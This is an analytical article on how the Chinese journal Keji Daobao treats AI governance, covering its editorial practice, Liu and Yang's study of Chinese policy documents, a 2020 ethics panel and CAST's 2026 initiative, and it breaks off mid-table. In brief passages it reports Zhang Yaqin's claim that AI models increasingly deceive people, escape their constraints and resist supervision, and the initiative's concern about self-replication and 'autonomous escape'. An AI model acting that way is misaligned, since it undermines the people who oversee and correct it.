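# Keji Daobao (科技导报), the journal of the China Association for Science and Technology, on AI governance

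## The journal, its publisher and how it chooses articles

Keji Daobao (科技导报, *Science & Technology Review*) is the general science journal of the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national organisation of China's scientific societies. It comes out twice a month, in Chinese, and a typical issue is about a topic such as rare earths, sports injuries or geothermal energy. It also publishes articles on the governance of artificial intelligence, meaning the laws, standards, ethics committees and international agreements intended to keep AI systems safe and under control. These articles are often one professor's opinion, but they can look like the official position of Chinese science because CAST owns the journal. To tell the difference, readers need to know something about CAST, the editors' habits and the kinds of articles they print.

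### CAST and the Party

In Chinese political vocabulary, CAST is a mass organisation (群众组织), a body of ordinary scientists and engineers that carries messages between them and the leadership. Cai Decheng, then the journal's deputy editor, described it in a speech to a national awards meeting for science journals, *找到位置、坚持特色、发挥功能,扮好自己特定的期刊角色* ("Find your place, keep your character, do your job"), printed in about 1993. Cai counted some 160 national societies and several million members, and called these experts independent and objective, with no ministry's interests to defend. Cai also said that the central leadership had repeatedly asked CAST for high-level advice on modernisation, and that the journal wanted to be a regular channel for it.

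CAST is less independent at the top, where it has a Party leadership group (党组), the kind of unit through which the Communist Party directs an organisation from within. The CAST speaker at the opening of a forum on AI and ethics in Shanghai in November 2025 was Wang Jinzhan, whom Fudan University's *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025) lists as a member of both that group and CAST's Secretariat.

CAST, which owns Keji Daobao, also helps to write policy for science journals. In 2019 it issued a joint document on building world-class science journals with the ministries of education and of science and the Party's Propaganda Department, which oversees ideology. According to *中国科技论文统计报告* (2021), the yearly statistics on Chinese scientific papers from the state research institute 中国科学技术信息研究所, the document carries out a decision of the Party's central reform commission, with the aim of putting Chinese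 journals in the world's first rank by 2035.

CAST's leaders have also run the journal. In January 2015 its editor-in-chief was Chen Zhangliang, a biologist who was also a vice-president of CAST, a member of its Secretariat and a former vice-chairman of the Guangxi regional government, according to the biographical note under *新年寄语* ("New Year message"; Chen, 2015). Twenty years earlier a CAST secretary headed the journal's press, according to the introduction to *读者座谈会来宾发言摘要实录*, Keji Daobao's abridged record of speeches at an anniversary meeting. This is good evidence that CAST's leaders can steer the journal, but no evidence that they approve individual articles, and the editors have said something close to the opposite.

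### From an overseas magazine to CAST's journal

Chinese-American scholars founded Keji Daobao in the United States in 1980, according to a column of readers' questions printed in 1985 below an article by John Linvill (林维尔). They published two issues in 1980 and one in 1981, then stopped. A press opened in Beijing in 1984 and relaunched the journal as a quarterly in 1985. Linvill's article is an example of what the early journal published. The editors had asked Linvill, a professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, to describe how the department and the local electronics firms had helped each other grow.

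A year after its relaunch, Keji Daobao still had strong American ties, with editorial boards in both China and the United States. The press had just sent representatives to visit more than sixty Chinese-American board members and scholars. By early 1992 the journal was receiving almost no manuscripts from overseas. The editors wrote in *编者的话* ("From the editors") that this was because Chinese scholars could now travel and see for themselves, and because the deeper problems of reform were hard to understand from abroad. They also mentioned complex factors in the wider environment, without naming them.

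According to Cai, the journal came under CAST's leadership in 1986 and formally became CAST's general academic journal in 1991. It became a monthly in 1991, and by 2013 it was appearing every ten days. Chen announced that it would appear twice a month from January 2015, and the catalogue record for Keji Daobao (2024) still lists 24 issues a year.

The readership is small. Chen reported about 6,000 print subscriptions in 2014 and about 5,000 electronic copies of each issue. Two decades earlier, Cai had said the journal was meant for scientists and intellectuals, especially senior ones, as well as university teachers and students, government advisers and decision-makers. According to Cai, an article can influence policy either because advisers and officials read it and take it into account, or because it first creates agreement among scientists, which officials then notice. Both are plausible,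 but Cai was speaking at a prize-giving and named no decision that an article had changed.

### What the different articles are worth as evidence

In their 1992 note, the editors wrote that any article represents only its author's views and not those of the editorial office, which is useful to know when reading the journal politically. The statement is old, but it dates from just after the journal became CAST's own, when the editors would have had good reason to say so if articles did represent the office's views.

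Each issue opens with a one-page foreword (卷首语). Since the eighth issue of 2004, the editors have invited a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering to write it, according to a call for papers, Keji Daobao (2013). A foreword carries more weight than a submitted essay because the editors chose its author, who has standing with the state. The opinion is still personal, and many forewords argue for the author's own field. An exception is the foreword to issue 11 of 2022, on self-reliance in science, which is as close as the editors normally come to giving the journal's own view. The index in Keji Daobao (2022) lists the editorial office as its author, the only such case among that year's 24 forewords.

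Policy recommendations appear under headings that change from year to year, including "Suggestions from science and technology workers" (科技工作者建议) and "Think-tank views" (智库观点). In its 2013 call for papers, the journal asked for concrete, practicable proposals. The recommendations show what an author wants the state to do, which can be quite different from what it is doing. Commentaries (科技评论) are looser and may only review events. A forum transcript can record several senior people's views at once, but the organisers picked the speakers and the editors may have cut the text, as they did with the anniversary speeches. The same caution applies to the journal's 2021 forum on scientists' duties.

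Keji Daobao checks research papers most closely. According to the author guide it printed in 2013, editors screen each manuscript, outside experts review it, and the editor-in-chief makes the final decision. This peer review tests a paper's method and argument and has little to do with whether its political judgements are official.

A statement by CAST itself, such as its 2026 initiative on AI, differs from an article in the journal because it commits an organisation that has a Party leadership group. Titles can obscure this difference. The "humanist declaration" at the end of Chen Yun's *AI时代的数智治理* ("Digital and intelligent governance in the AI era") commits only Chen, a professor of politics.

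### How a special topic comes about

A special topic (专题) is a group of articles on one subject that the editors plan together and print in one issue, often with a scientific society. If the journal has an agenda of its own, its special topics should show it. Liu Zhiyuan, who works at the journal's press, described how the press works with societies in *综合性科技期刊与学会合作出版专题的实践* ("Publishing special topics with societies: a general science journal's practice"), published in a trade journal for editors. According to Liu (2024), the press approaches a society through its council, its secretariat or one of its specialist branches. The cooperation then has four parts.

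The partners first agree on the direction of the topic, which can come from a society's anniversary. Issue 13 of 2020 opened with a foreword on the 110 years of the Geographical Society of China, and its special topic was the state of Chinese geography. The same two authors wrote the foreword and the leading article. The annual index names no organiser, but the journal and the society very likely produced the issue together.

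A detailed publication plan follows. Its effects are visible when an issue's foreword and articles share a theme. Issue 16 of 2022 had a foreword on "strategic scientists", the senior figures who are supposed to direct large national programmes, followed by nine articles on much the same theme. The foreword and articles don't always match, however. Two issues later, the special topic was ethics, but the foreword was about sorting centres for waste plastic.

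The third part is review. Liu speaks of organising high-quality review and drawing on the societies' experts. The risk is that a society that helps to find authors may also know most of the qualified reviewers, and in a small field authors and reviewers will be colleagues. A special topic may therefore be a better guide to what a discipline's leading figures agree on than to what they dispute.

The last step is publicity, through as many channels as the partners can find. According to Chen's message for 2015, the press promoted 59 papers on the social networks Weibo and WeChat in 2014, and 12 through the Chinese edition of EurekAlert!, an American news service for research. It also held a public seminar on heat treatment for tumours, one of that year's ten special topics.

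Liu thinks the partnerships have made the journal better known and more useful to the disciplines, but Liu is an insider. The procedure itself is believable and consistent with the indexes.

### Special topics on AI

The annual indexes for 2020, 2022 and 2023 contain no special topic on AI ethics, AI safety or AI governance, but three groups of articles cover closely related subjects. The indexes do not give the groups' titles or organisers, so the subjects below come from the article titles.

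| Issue | Subject | Articles | Nearest to AI governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020, no. 5 | Governance of science and technology | 12 | Liang Zheng and Wu Peiyi on data-governance policies in different countries |
| 2022, no. 18 | Science and technology ethics | 10 | Lu Yi and Cui Zhongliang on research into AI ethics in China |
| 2023, no. 7 | Technology ethics and research misconduct | 6 | Li Dexin and Gong Zhichao on ethical decisions in self-driving algorithms; Mao Muran and Dong Xiaomei on privacy; Yang Lili and Feng Zilong on "smart" publishing |

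The editors took up science and technology ethics governance (科技伦理治理) most clearly in the 2022 group. The phrase is the Chinese policy term for the rules, committees and training meant to keep research within ethical limits. Five of the group's ten articles concern medicine or biology, and one concerns AI. The group in Keji Daobao (2023) leans more towards information technology. It also includes a piece by Yang Shujuan on what scientific societies can do for ethics governance, a subject close to CAST's own interests.

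Otherwise, articles on AI policy appear only one or two at a time. The same 2023 issue has a recommendation by Jin Yifeng and Ma Zhonghong on AI in criminal investigation, and the index in Keji Daobao (2020) lists a think-tank article on the updated American plan for AI research. None of the 72 forewords in the three years is about AI governance, though one in 2020 is about AI in manufacturing.

On the present evidence, readers have to piece together the journal's thinking on AI governance from individual articles, such as Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang's policy study of regulation and technological catch-up. A single article on AI, even a good one prominently placed, doesn't show that the editors or a society planned a campaign around it. The years 2021 and 2024 onwards may look different, since AI has become a much larger political subject.

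### Three tests of official standing

The easiest way to judge how official an article is would be to check the author's employer. Someone at a CAST institute or a ministry's research centre has superiors with a stake in the policy, and is likely to know what they think. A university post is much weaker evidence of official backing, since China's leading universities are public and employ people of many opinions. Even when a university has ties to CAST, the author may not. Chen Yun has an address at Fudan, which shares an ethics institute with CAST, but Chen's author note lists comparative politics and political economy as research fields and mentions no CAST post.

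The journal's 2013 author guide told authors to name their grants, with project numbers, in a footnote on the first page, so readers can often find out who funded a paper. A grant shows that a public body thought the question worth paying for, but not that it liked the answer. A ministry that commissions a study of a rule it is drafting has a much closer interest in the result than a foundation that funds a professor's open application.

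Agreement with state documents is the most informative test and the easiest to misuse. The state measures on AI ethics quoted in October 2025 by 新民晚报's *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), an article in a Shanghai evening newspaper, are a convenient yardstick. Article 9 makes universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for ethics management in their own AI work, and directs those with the means to set up an AI ethics committee. Article 15 lists five matters for ethics reviewers to examine: fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency and explainability, traceable responsibility, and the qualifications of staff. Almost anyone who writes about AI ethics, in any country, favours fairness and transparency, so agreement on those principles shows very little. Agreement on a specific requirement, such as keeping logs that trace a fault to one stage of a system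 and one responsible person, counts for more.

Dates also matter, because an author who proposed such a device before the state adopted it may have influenced the policy or heard about it early, while a later author may only be repeating it. The journal received Chen Yun's essay in June 2025 and the revised version in March 2026, so any overlap with the measures could have been in the original or added in revision.

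## Policy researchers on regulation and technological catch-up

Between late 2024 and early 2026, Keji Daobao published three pieces whose authors want China to develop AI fast and to regulate it in a more balanced way. They are a foreword by a computer scientist, a theoretical article on catching up with the leading countries, and a count of Chinese policy documents.

### Opportunity, risk and rivalry

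Zhang Yaqin is the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research and a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In the foreword to issue 21 of 2025, *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seize the great opportunity of AI"), Zhang (2025) is mostly optimistic. Zhang expects more than a tenth of new cars to have highly automated driving by 2030 and robots to reach roughly human dexterity by about 2035. Zhang also expects the market for the most advanced general-purpose models to shrink to eight to ten global companies, three or four of them Chinese, and advises China to build efficient, low-cost models and apply them deeply in particular industries.

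One of the foreword's five parts covers risk. Zhang writes that the danger of malicious use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields has gone from "low" to "medium", but doesn't say whose scale this is. Zhang also writes that models increasingly deceive people, escape their constraints and resist supervision, especially when a new version comes out. Agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals with some independence, will be hard to predict and could set off chain reactions. In Zhang's view, the world is getting worse at governing AI because regulation lags behind the technology and geopolitics hinders cooperation.

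The list is grave for such a cheerful foreword. Zhang responds with a brief call for more global cooperation and new governance mechanisms, but proposes no rule for China and doesn't suggest slowing down. The concern is probably sincere, since Zhang co-founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading scientists, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item from Zhang's institute.

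The theoretical article appeared a year earlier, in a special topic on "cross-domain AI technology" in issue 23 of 2024. The journal therefore planned a group of articles on AI that year, but on technology rather than governance. In *人工智能技术追赶与新兴风险的潜在关联分析* ("Possible links between AI catch-up and new risks"), Li Fang, Wang Jingjing, Huang Ying and colleagues (2024) start from the theory of technological catch-up, which deals with how latecomers close the gap with leaders, and connect it with three kinds of risk.

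- **Perception** (风险认知) is about whether people see a danger coming. Li and colleagues want early warning to be part of the basic analysis of catch-up.
- **Application** (场景风险) is about where a system is used. Because the danger differs between uses, they expect the way of catching up to differ too. A country might, for example, go more cautiously in medicine than in translation.
- **Rivalry** (博弈风险, literally "game risk") comes from the interaction of technology, politics and risk. Li and colleagues think it increasingly makes catching up less efficient.

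In this account, rivalry between states matters mainly because it holds back the country that is behind. This differs from the common worry in AI safety that a race makes everyone careless. Li and colleagues offer categories without measurements, so the article does not estimate how much early warning would cost or how much rivalry slows development.

### How Liu and Yang counted China's AI policies

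Issue 5 of 2026 carried *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* ("Structural characteristics and optimisation paths of China's AI governance policies") by Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang, under the heading "Policy recommendations". They examined what China's rules on AI cover. Liu and Yang (2026) write that the United States puts innovation first and the European Union puts ethics first, while China's principle is to give development and security equal weight. This principle appears in Article 3 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services.

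Liu and Yang searched the websites of the Party's Central Committee, the State Council and several ministries and regulators. Their keywords were AI, data, network, information, algorithm, compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems) and ethics. They kept 42 documents from January 2017 to April 2024, 35 of them from 2021 to 2023.

They then coded each document by hand in three ways:

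- **Issue:** data protection, algorithm safety, compute, or comprehensive governance, which covers general plans, principles and ethics norms.
- **Actor:** those who manage, develop, supply or use AI.
- **Instrument:** plans, laws and regulations, standards, or principles.

A document can be coded for several issues and several actors but only one instrument. Liu and Yang's worked example is the ethics norms for "new generation" AI, published in September 2021 by a committee that the science ministry set up. The main chapters give norms for managing, developing, supplying and using AI, so all four actors get a 1. Comprehensive governance gets a 1 and the other three issues get 0. Standards get a 1 and the other instruments get 0. The document therefore adds four codes to the actor total and one each to the issue and instrument totals.

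Two of these decisions are debatable. Liu and Yang list protecting privacy and security among the norms' six basic requirements, yet they enter 0 for data protection. They also class the norms as "standards", though their definition of principles, as soft guidance on ethics and ideas of development, seems to fit at least as well. The sample has only six standards and five principles, so moving this document from standards to principles would reverse their order.

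Of the 42 documents in the sample, 22 are laws and regulations and 9 are plans. Data protection accounts for 35 of the 64 issue codes, algorithm safety for 15, comprehensive governance for 12 and compute for 2. Of the 115 actor codes, 37 are for managers, 34 for developers, 34 for suppliers and 10 for users.

Liu and Yang see three imbalances in the state's approach to regulation. The state has concentrated on data and neglected compute, which could waste energy and create security holes in computing centres. It has also neglected users, who lack good remedies when an algorithm treats them unfairly. And it relies too much on hard law (binding statutes and regulations) and too little on soft law such as standards and principles. Liu and Yang fear that compliance costs will crowd out innovation.

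### What the counts can and cannot show

The most serious problem is that every document counts the same, even though two strict documents on compute could matter more than twenty vague ones on data. The Personal Information Protection Law is a national statute with heavy fines, but it adds no more to the total for laws and regulations than a departmental rule. Liu and Yang's category for algorithm safety even includes documents on pop-up windows and comment threads. The codes also don't record whether anyone enforces a rule.

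The keywords may also have skewed the result. "Data", "network" and "information" would all tend to bring in documents on data protection, while only one keyword refers to compute. Some of the gap is surely real, since China has passed major data laws, but this kind of search can't show how much.

The finding about users is weaker than it looks, because the meaning of "user" changes. In the coding scheme, users are the places where AI is used, such as government offices, finance, medicine, education and farming. In the discussion, they are ordinary people who need protection from algorithms. The word therefore covers both a hospital that uses a diagnostic system and a patient whom the system misjudges. A law can also protect people by binding companies, and Liu and Yang's codes would then record the companies. The share for users also depends on the denominator. Users account for 10 of 115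 codes, or under 9%, but if each document counts once per actor, as in the worked example, 10 of 42 documents deal with users, or 24%.

Liu and Yang say they coded in two rounds to reduce errors. They do not say how many people did the coding or give an agreement rate, the usual check on whether two people would code the same document alike. This matters for the small categories, because coding one document differently could halve the figure for compute, though it would barely change the 35 codes for data.

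Their charts break the codes down by issue, and in two places the charts don't match what they write.

| Share of each issue's codes | Data protection | Algorithm safety | Compute | Comprehensive governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users, among actors | 6.12% | 7.14% | 0% | 16.67% |
| Plans | 20.00% | 13.34% | 100% | 16.67% |
| Laws and regulations | 57.14% | 60.00% | 0% | 25.00% |
| Standards | 11.43% | 13.33% | 0% | 33.33% |
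| Principles | 11.43% | 13.33% | 0% | 25.00% |

Liu and Yang write that users' share is below 10% in all three main issues (data, algorithms and comprehensive governance), but their chart gives 16.67% for comprehensive governance. The four actors' shares there fit 10, 8, 7 and 5 codes out of 30, which would mean that 5 of the 12 general documents deal with users, compared with 3 of the 15 on algorithms. The higher figure may still support their argument, because users appear most often in the general documents, only a quarter of which are laws or regulations, and seldom in the areas where binding rules dominate.

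Liu and Yang also write that comprehensive governance relies mainly on plans, at 33.33%. This looks like a slip, because in the chart that figure appears to belong to standards, while plans have 16.67%. The shares correspond to two plans, three laws or regulations, four standards and three principles. Their conclusion that soft law dominates this area still holds, since standards and principles together make up seven of the twelve.

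The researchers may be right about compute and users, but their recommendations rest mostly on their judgement. They give no comparable count for the United States or the European Union, so there is no benchmark for "too much hard law". They also present no evidence from companies that regulation has discouraged innovation.

### The proposals and the law since April 2024

Liu and Yang last revised their study in May 2025, and Chinese law had already changed by the time it was published. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, China mostly regulates AI through separate rules for particular technologies and uses. These cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, labels on AI-made content, ethics and human-like services.

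Liu and Yang want the state to classify and grade compute resources and to support "green" and secure compute. The state has since become much more active on compute, mainly through administrative measures. In January 2026 the industry ministry ordered automated monitoring of compute resources in all 31 provincial-level regions by the end of the year, China Central Television (2026) reported in *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* ("Industry ministry: automated monitoring of compute"). Inspectors in Shanghai are checking large compute facilities against mandatory energy limits under a notice on industrial energy saving from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). The national planning commission has also warned against a headlong rush to build compute networks, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. These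 measures address the worry about waste quite well. The grading proposal remains largely unmet, since monitoring measures how much compute exists without grading it.

Meanwhile, the state has continued to add data rules. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft opinions with twelve measures on data for AI, including lawful use in training and liability when data is transferred, as Gao Kang (2026) reported in *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* ("Data administration plans better data rules for AI").

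The most unusual proposal is an "algorithm user committee" through which people could object to automated decisions. Liu and Yang do not explain who would sit on it or whether companies would have to obey it. Users already had some rights of this kind. Since 2022, apps that recommend content have had to let users turn off personalised recommendations and explain the basic logic behind them, as Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026) set out in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A panorama of China's AI regulations"). Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law goes further, letting people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them and refuse one made by automated means alone. Liu and Yang would add a collective body, which has no clear counterpart in the newer rules.

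They also want compulsory operating standards for users in high-risk sectors such as financial technology. Such standards would give users a duty rather than a right, and they make more sense for a bank's staff than for its customers.

Under "extended producer responsibility", an idea borrowed from environmental policy, developers and suppliers would have to give users safety training and risk warnings. The closest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover only human-like AI services, which imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user (translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026). Providers must offer a mode for minors with reminders of reality, time limits and parental controls (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in China*). Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI services"), find the rules' key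 concepts poorly defined and want separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

Liu and Yang want a dedicated AI law for biometrics, public surveillance and other high-risk uses, with criminal liability for data abuse and algorithmic discrimination. In *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China to speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation"), Qin Jianxing (2026) reported for the news magazine Caixin that China still had no such law in early November 2026. The day before the report, a planning commission official had promised faster work on one, along with legislation on data, compute and algorithms.

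The National People's Congress Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan lists 34 bills for continued or first deliberation, and none is about AI. AI appears only among the preparatory projects, which still need research and drafting. This timetable is slower than the promises of speed common this year would suggest.

China did pass an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, that added the law's first article on AI. The article commits the state to better ethics norms, risk monitoring and safety oversight. It contains no detailed policy or means of carrying this out, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI*. The amendment also raises fines, and serious offenders can lose their business licences, according to China Daily's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law highlighting safe AI development*.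 These tougher penalties are not the new criminal offences that Liu and Yang had in mind.

Liu and Yang prefer to govern generative AI and quantum computing through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed, combined with self-regulation by industry. The AI ethics measures of April 2026 go some way towards self-regulation. A company or university first has its own ethics committee or an outside service centre review a project. Outside experts must check the result only for listed high-risk work, such as highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake, according to an official explanation in China Electronics News. The experts have 30 days to reply.

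This is close to the mix Liu and Yang recommend, with binding rules that leave much of the judgement to institutions. But the idea is unlikely to have come from them, since self-review was already the core of the state's 2023 ethics rules, as Geopolitechs notes in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Sandboxes have been taken up less. The closest measure is a pilot programme for ethics review in selected provinces, announced in Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The programme tests the review system, whereas a sandbox would test products under lighter rules.

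### Employers and funding

This study is closer to the state than most professors' essays, judging by employment. Liu works at the China National Institute of Standardization and is also affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institutes of Science and Development, where Yang is a researcher. The funding came from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the standardisation institute's president's fund.

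The market regulator, which funded the work, has an interest in one of the findings. It oversees standards and has led or coordinated work on 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Liu and Yang conclude that China has too few standards for AI and should use more soft law, which would mean more work for both the regulator and Liu's institute. They may well be right, but independent evidence would be most useful for this recommendation. The regulator's money is weaker evidence of official support for the user committee or the new criminal offences, which don't obviously benefit the regulator.

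## Scientists' duties and international agreement

Liu and Yang look mainly to the state for rules on AI. Five years earlier, Keji Daobao published a different view, in which scientists help govern the technologies they create and agree on common rules with colleagues abroad. The fullest version is *认识及应对新兴技术带来的伦理问题* ("Understanding and responding to the ethical problems of emerging technologies"), an edited transcript of a panel discussion, published in issue 2 of 2021.

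### The 2020 panel

The panel took place at the second World Science and Technology Development Forum, which CAST and China's two national academies hosted in Beijing in November 2020, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's notice *The 2nd World Science and Technology Development Forum Held in Beijing* (2020). The sponsors included UNESCO, the International Science Council and the World Federation of Engineering Organizations (WFEO). More than 26 million people watched the forum online, according to WFEO's *Report on the second World Forum on Science and Technology Development*.

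Harry Shum (沈向洋), a computer scientist with a post at Tsinghua University, asked the questions. The journal lists seven guests and prints remarks from all of them except Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information, who has only a caption.

The transcript's main arguments are clear enough, but its exact wording isn't reliable. The same heading appears above two different speakers' remarks, and a passage on animal experiments has "destructiveness" where the speaker almost certainly meant "reduction", one of the three standard principles for such experiments.

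Gong Ke, then WFEO's president, sorted the ethical problems of new technologies into three classes. The first is uncontrollable risk, such as the unknown effects of gene editing on a person's later health. The second is infringement of people's rights, for example through the misuse of personal data in AI. The third is responsibility, such as who is accountable when a driverless car crashes.

WFEO had compared AI principles from many universities and countries, and Gong said they were very similar. The differences came from countries' stages of development. Some countries stress data protection, while some developing countries ask what there is to protect if nobody shares any data. WFEO's own principles include both protection and sharing, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the two conflict when, for example, someone asks a hospital for patient records.

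Qiao Jie, who ran Peking University Third Hospital, wanted more staff for research ethics, more training and a complete system of oversight. Under this system, researchers would declare a project beforehand, accept supervision during it and be subject to follow-up afterwards. The Party's central reform commission had approved a plan for a national ethics committee in July 2019, so Qiao was partly asking the state to carry out its own decision. Qiao also warned that heavy regulation could stifle science.

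Pu Muming, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the most hopeful about global codes of conduct. Pu took as a model the scientists who had learned to alter DNA in the 1970s. They themselves recognised the dangers, met to discuss limits and wrote guidance that later spread around the world. Pu apparently meant the Asilomar conference of 1975 and scientists' temporary moratorium on their own work. Two of the conference's organisers joined a call in 2015 for a similar pause on germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit, according to *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing debate*.

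Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher whom the journal lists as convener of UNESCO's AI ethics committee, saw two obstacles to agreement. Countries don't understand each other's ethical frameworks well, and competition makes them reluctant to settle on a common one. Meetings can help with the first obstacle. Verbeek suggested addressing the second with shared tools for forecasting a technology's effects on society. This suggestion is weak, because rivals can agree on a forecast and still compete.

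Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, was the only speaker from a company. He described two voluntary arrangements: Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee, which had six working groups, and the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies, academics and officials. Baidu had been the first Chinese company to join the partnership.

### Xue Lan's case against declarations

Xue Lan, a policy scholar who headed Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, gave the most original argument, which conflicts with Pu's. Xue said that eminent scientists in Western countries used to meet and write a declaration, and everyone followed it. Xue thinks this no longer works because far more people now do research, in countries with different values, religions and levels of development.

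Xue's evidence came from gene editing. Researchers published 7 papers on it in 2012 and 2,750 in 2018. The papers had more than 36,000 authors, at over 3,600 institutions in 92 countries. In a survey of these authors, 40% of those who replied had never heard of the sixty or so declarations on gene editing, and only 20% had really studied them. Asked whether to pause gene editing, 30% were in favour, over 50% against and 14% neutral.

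Xue admitted that the response rate was low, and the transcript includes neither the rate nor the number of replies. People who care about ethics are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. If so, the true share who had never heard of the declarations would be above 40%. Without the numbers this is a guess, and the percentages are best treated as rough.

In *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, Brokowski (2018) counted 61 reports and statements on germline editing from about three years, which is probably where Xue's figure comes from. Most came from Europe and the United States, and China has no separate row in Brokowski's table. This supports Xue's complaint about a Western club, but the list also includes statements from the White House, the drug company Merck and the Muslim Council of Britain. Many of the statements were advice to governments or the public, and a plant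 geneticist had little reason to study them.

The moratorium figures are harder to interpret because the question, as printed, was about pausing gene editing in general, which would include crops and ordinary medical treatment. A scientist could sensibly reject that and still want a ban on editing embryos. The well-known scientists who called for a moratorium in *Nature* took roughly this position, opposing heritable editing while supporting other uses, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

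Xue concluded from the split that many researchers had not thought hard about the question, but people can think hard and still disagree. The bodies whose statements Brokowski counted had presumably thought hard about it, and they weren't unanimous either. They held germline editing impermissible for the time being in 54% of the statements, and in another 11% they agreed but were open to allowing it later under conditions. Most of the rest were unclear.

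The history offers better evidence for Xue's view. In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted a summit in Washington which concluded that heritable gene editing would be "irresponsible" until scientists knew more about its safety and society broadly agreed. The declaration had the backing of China's own academy, but it did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited babies three years later. Qiao thought the researcher had meant no harm and had skipped proper discussion and informed consent, but more training would have helped only if ignorance was the cause.

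Xue proposed franker dialogue, a larger role for scientific societies in forming agreement, and international bodies that include companies, civil groups and developing countries. Giving the societies a larger role comes close to the method Xue had just said no longer works. It would improve on that method only if the societies reached their ordinary members, which the survey suggests declarations fail to do.

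### Does the analogy carry over to AI?

Xue said that AI had similar problems but gave no figures for it. Gene editing is cheap, as Qiao pointed out, and thousands of institutions can do it, whereas a few companies with enormous computing resources build the most capable AI models. With fewer people to persuade, agreement on AI might be easier than one would expect from Xue's numbers.

Scientists have less power over these companies, though. A journal can reject an unethical paper and a funder can withdraw a grant, but a company that sells its models doesn't need publications or grants. In a Fudan University report on trends in global AI governance, Yao Xu, Jiang Tianjiao, Xin Yanyan and colleagues (2026) write that companies control key resources in models, compute and data, and increasingly take part in making policy and standards. Pu's example from the 1970s worked because the people who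 saw the danger could also stop the experiments, whereas an AI researcher who sees a danger at a company may have no say over whether a model is released.

Xue seems to have accepted this for AI. In an interview with Tsinghua, Xue discussed the 2021 ethics norms from the science ministry's committee, which Liu and Yang used as their coding example. Xue said the norms would give companies clear standards and government departments a useful guide.

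Eminent people still write declarations, but they now address them to different readers. In March 2026 the Elders, an organisation of former leaders, published a declaration in which a group of AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of state called on governments to regulate AI and rejected the idea that companies would regulate themselves. The Beijing Science Declaration of October 2026, from a meeting of the International Science Council, is closer to the older kind. China News Service (2026) reported that its supporters want common norms for using AI in research, so that others can reproduce and trace the results. Scientists are more likely to succeed in governing this use of AI, because universities and journals can enforce such norms.

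The United Nations has built something like the inclusive mechanism Xue wanted. Governments, companies and academics met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first UN dialogue on AI governance, where a scientific panel of 40 independent experts presented its report, according to Xinhua. The panel assesses the evidence and leaves decisions to governments and companies. Xue spoke at a side event and again defended open scientific cooperation.

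### The initiative of April 2026

CAST made its own attempt at agreement among scientists on 13 April 2026, with an initiative drafted by sixteen organisations. Its title, *全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议*, means "Initiative of scientific and technological societies on global AI governance". The official English title, "Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance", wrongly suggests a worldwide society. None of the sixteen organisations is an AI company. Thirteen are Chinese societies, for fields such as computing, automation, cryptology, and command and control, according to the list in a repost by the Hangzhou Digital Economy Federation. The other three are international bodies for digital mapping of the Earth, robotics and smart manufacturing.

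The societies make five groups of commitments:

- **Benefit:** research should serve human wellbeing, and researchers should share useful results.
- **Safety:** AI must stay under human control. The societies want routine ethics reviews, joint safety research and early warning of risks, including loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape".
- **Fairness:** all countries should take part equally, with joint research and training for developing countries.
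- **Cooperation:** scientists should work towards common standards and help to create an international AI institution within the UN framework, a much vaguer idea than Chen Yun's global regulator.
- **Communication:** societies should explain AI and its risks to the public and tighten ethical checks in academic publishing.

The text provides no means of enforcement. It has no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties, and no body to receive complaints, so a society could sign it without changing anything.

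Scientific societies can exert pressure through membership, conferences and journals, and CAST had just done so. In late March, it and several societies announced a boycott of a leading AI conference that had barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers because of a US sanctions list, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026). CAST was defending Chinese researchers' access to the conference. The initiative contains no similar threat against laboratories that ignore safety.

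### How closely the societies follow the government

The societies cite the government's 2023 proposal by name and borrow a good deal from it. The comparison below uses the official English texts, with the *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the left.

| Subject | Government, 2023 | Societies, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | "increasing the wellbeing of humanity" | The same phrase |
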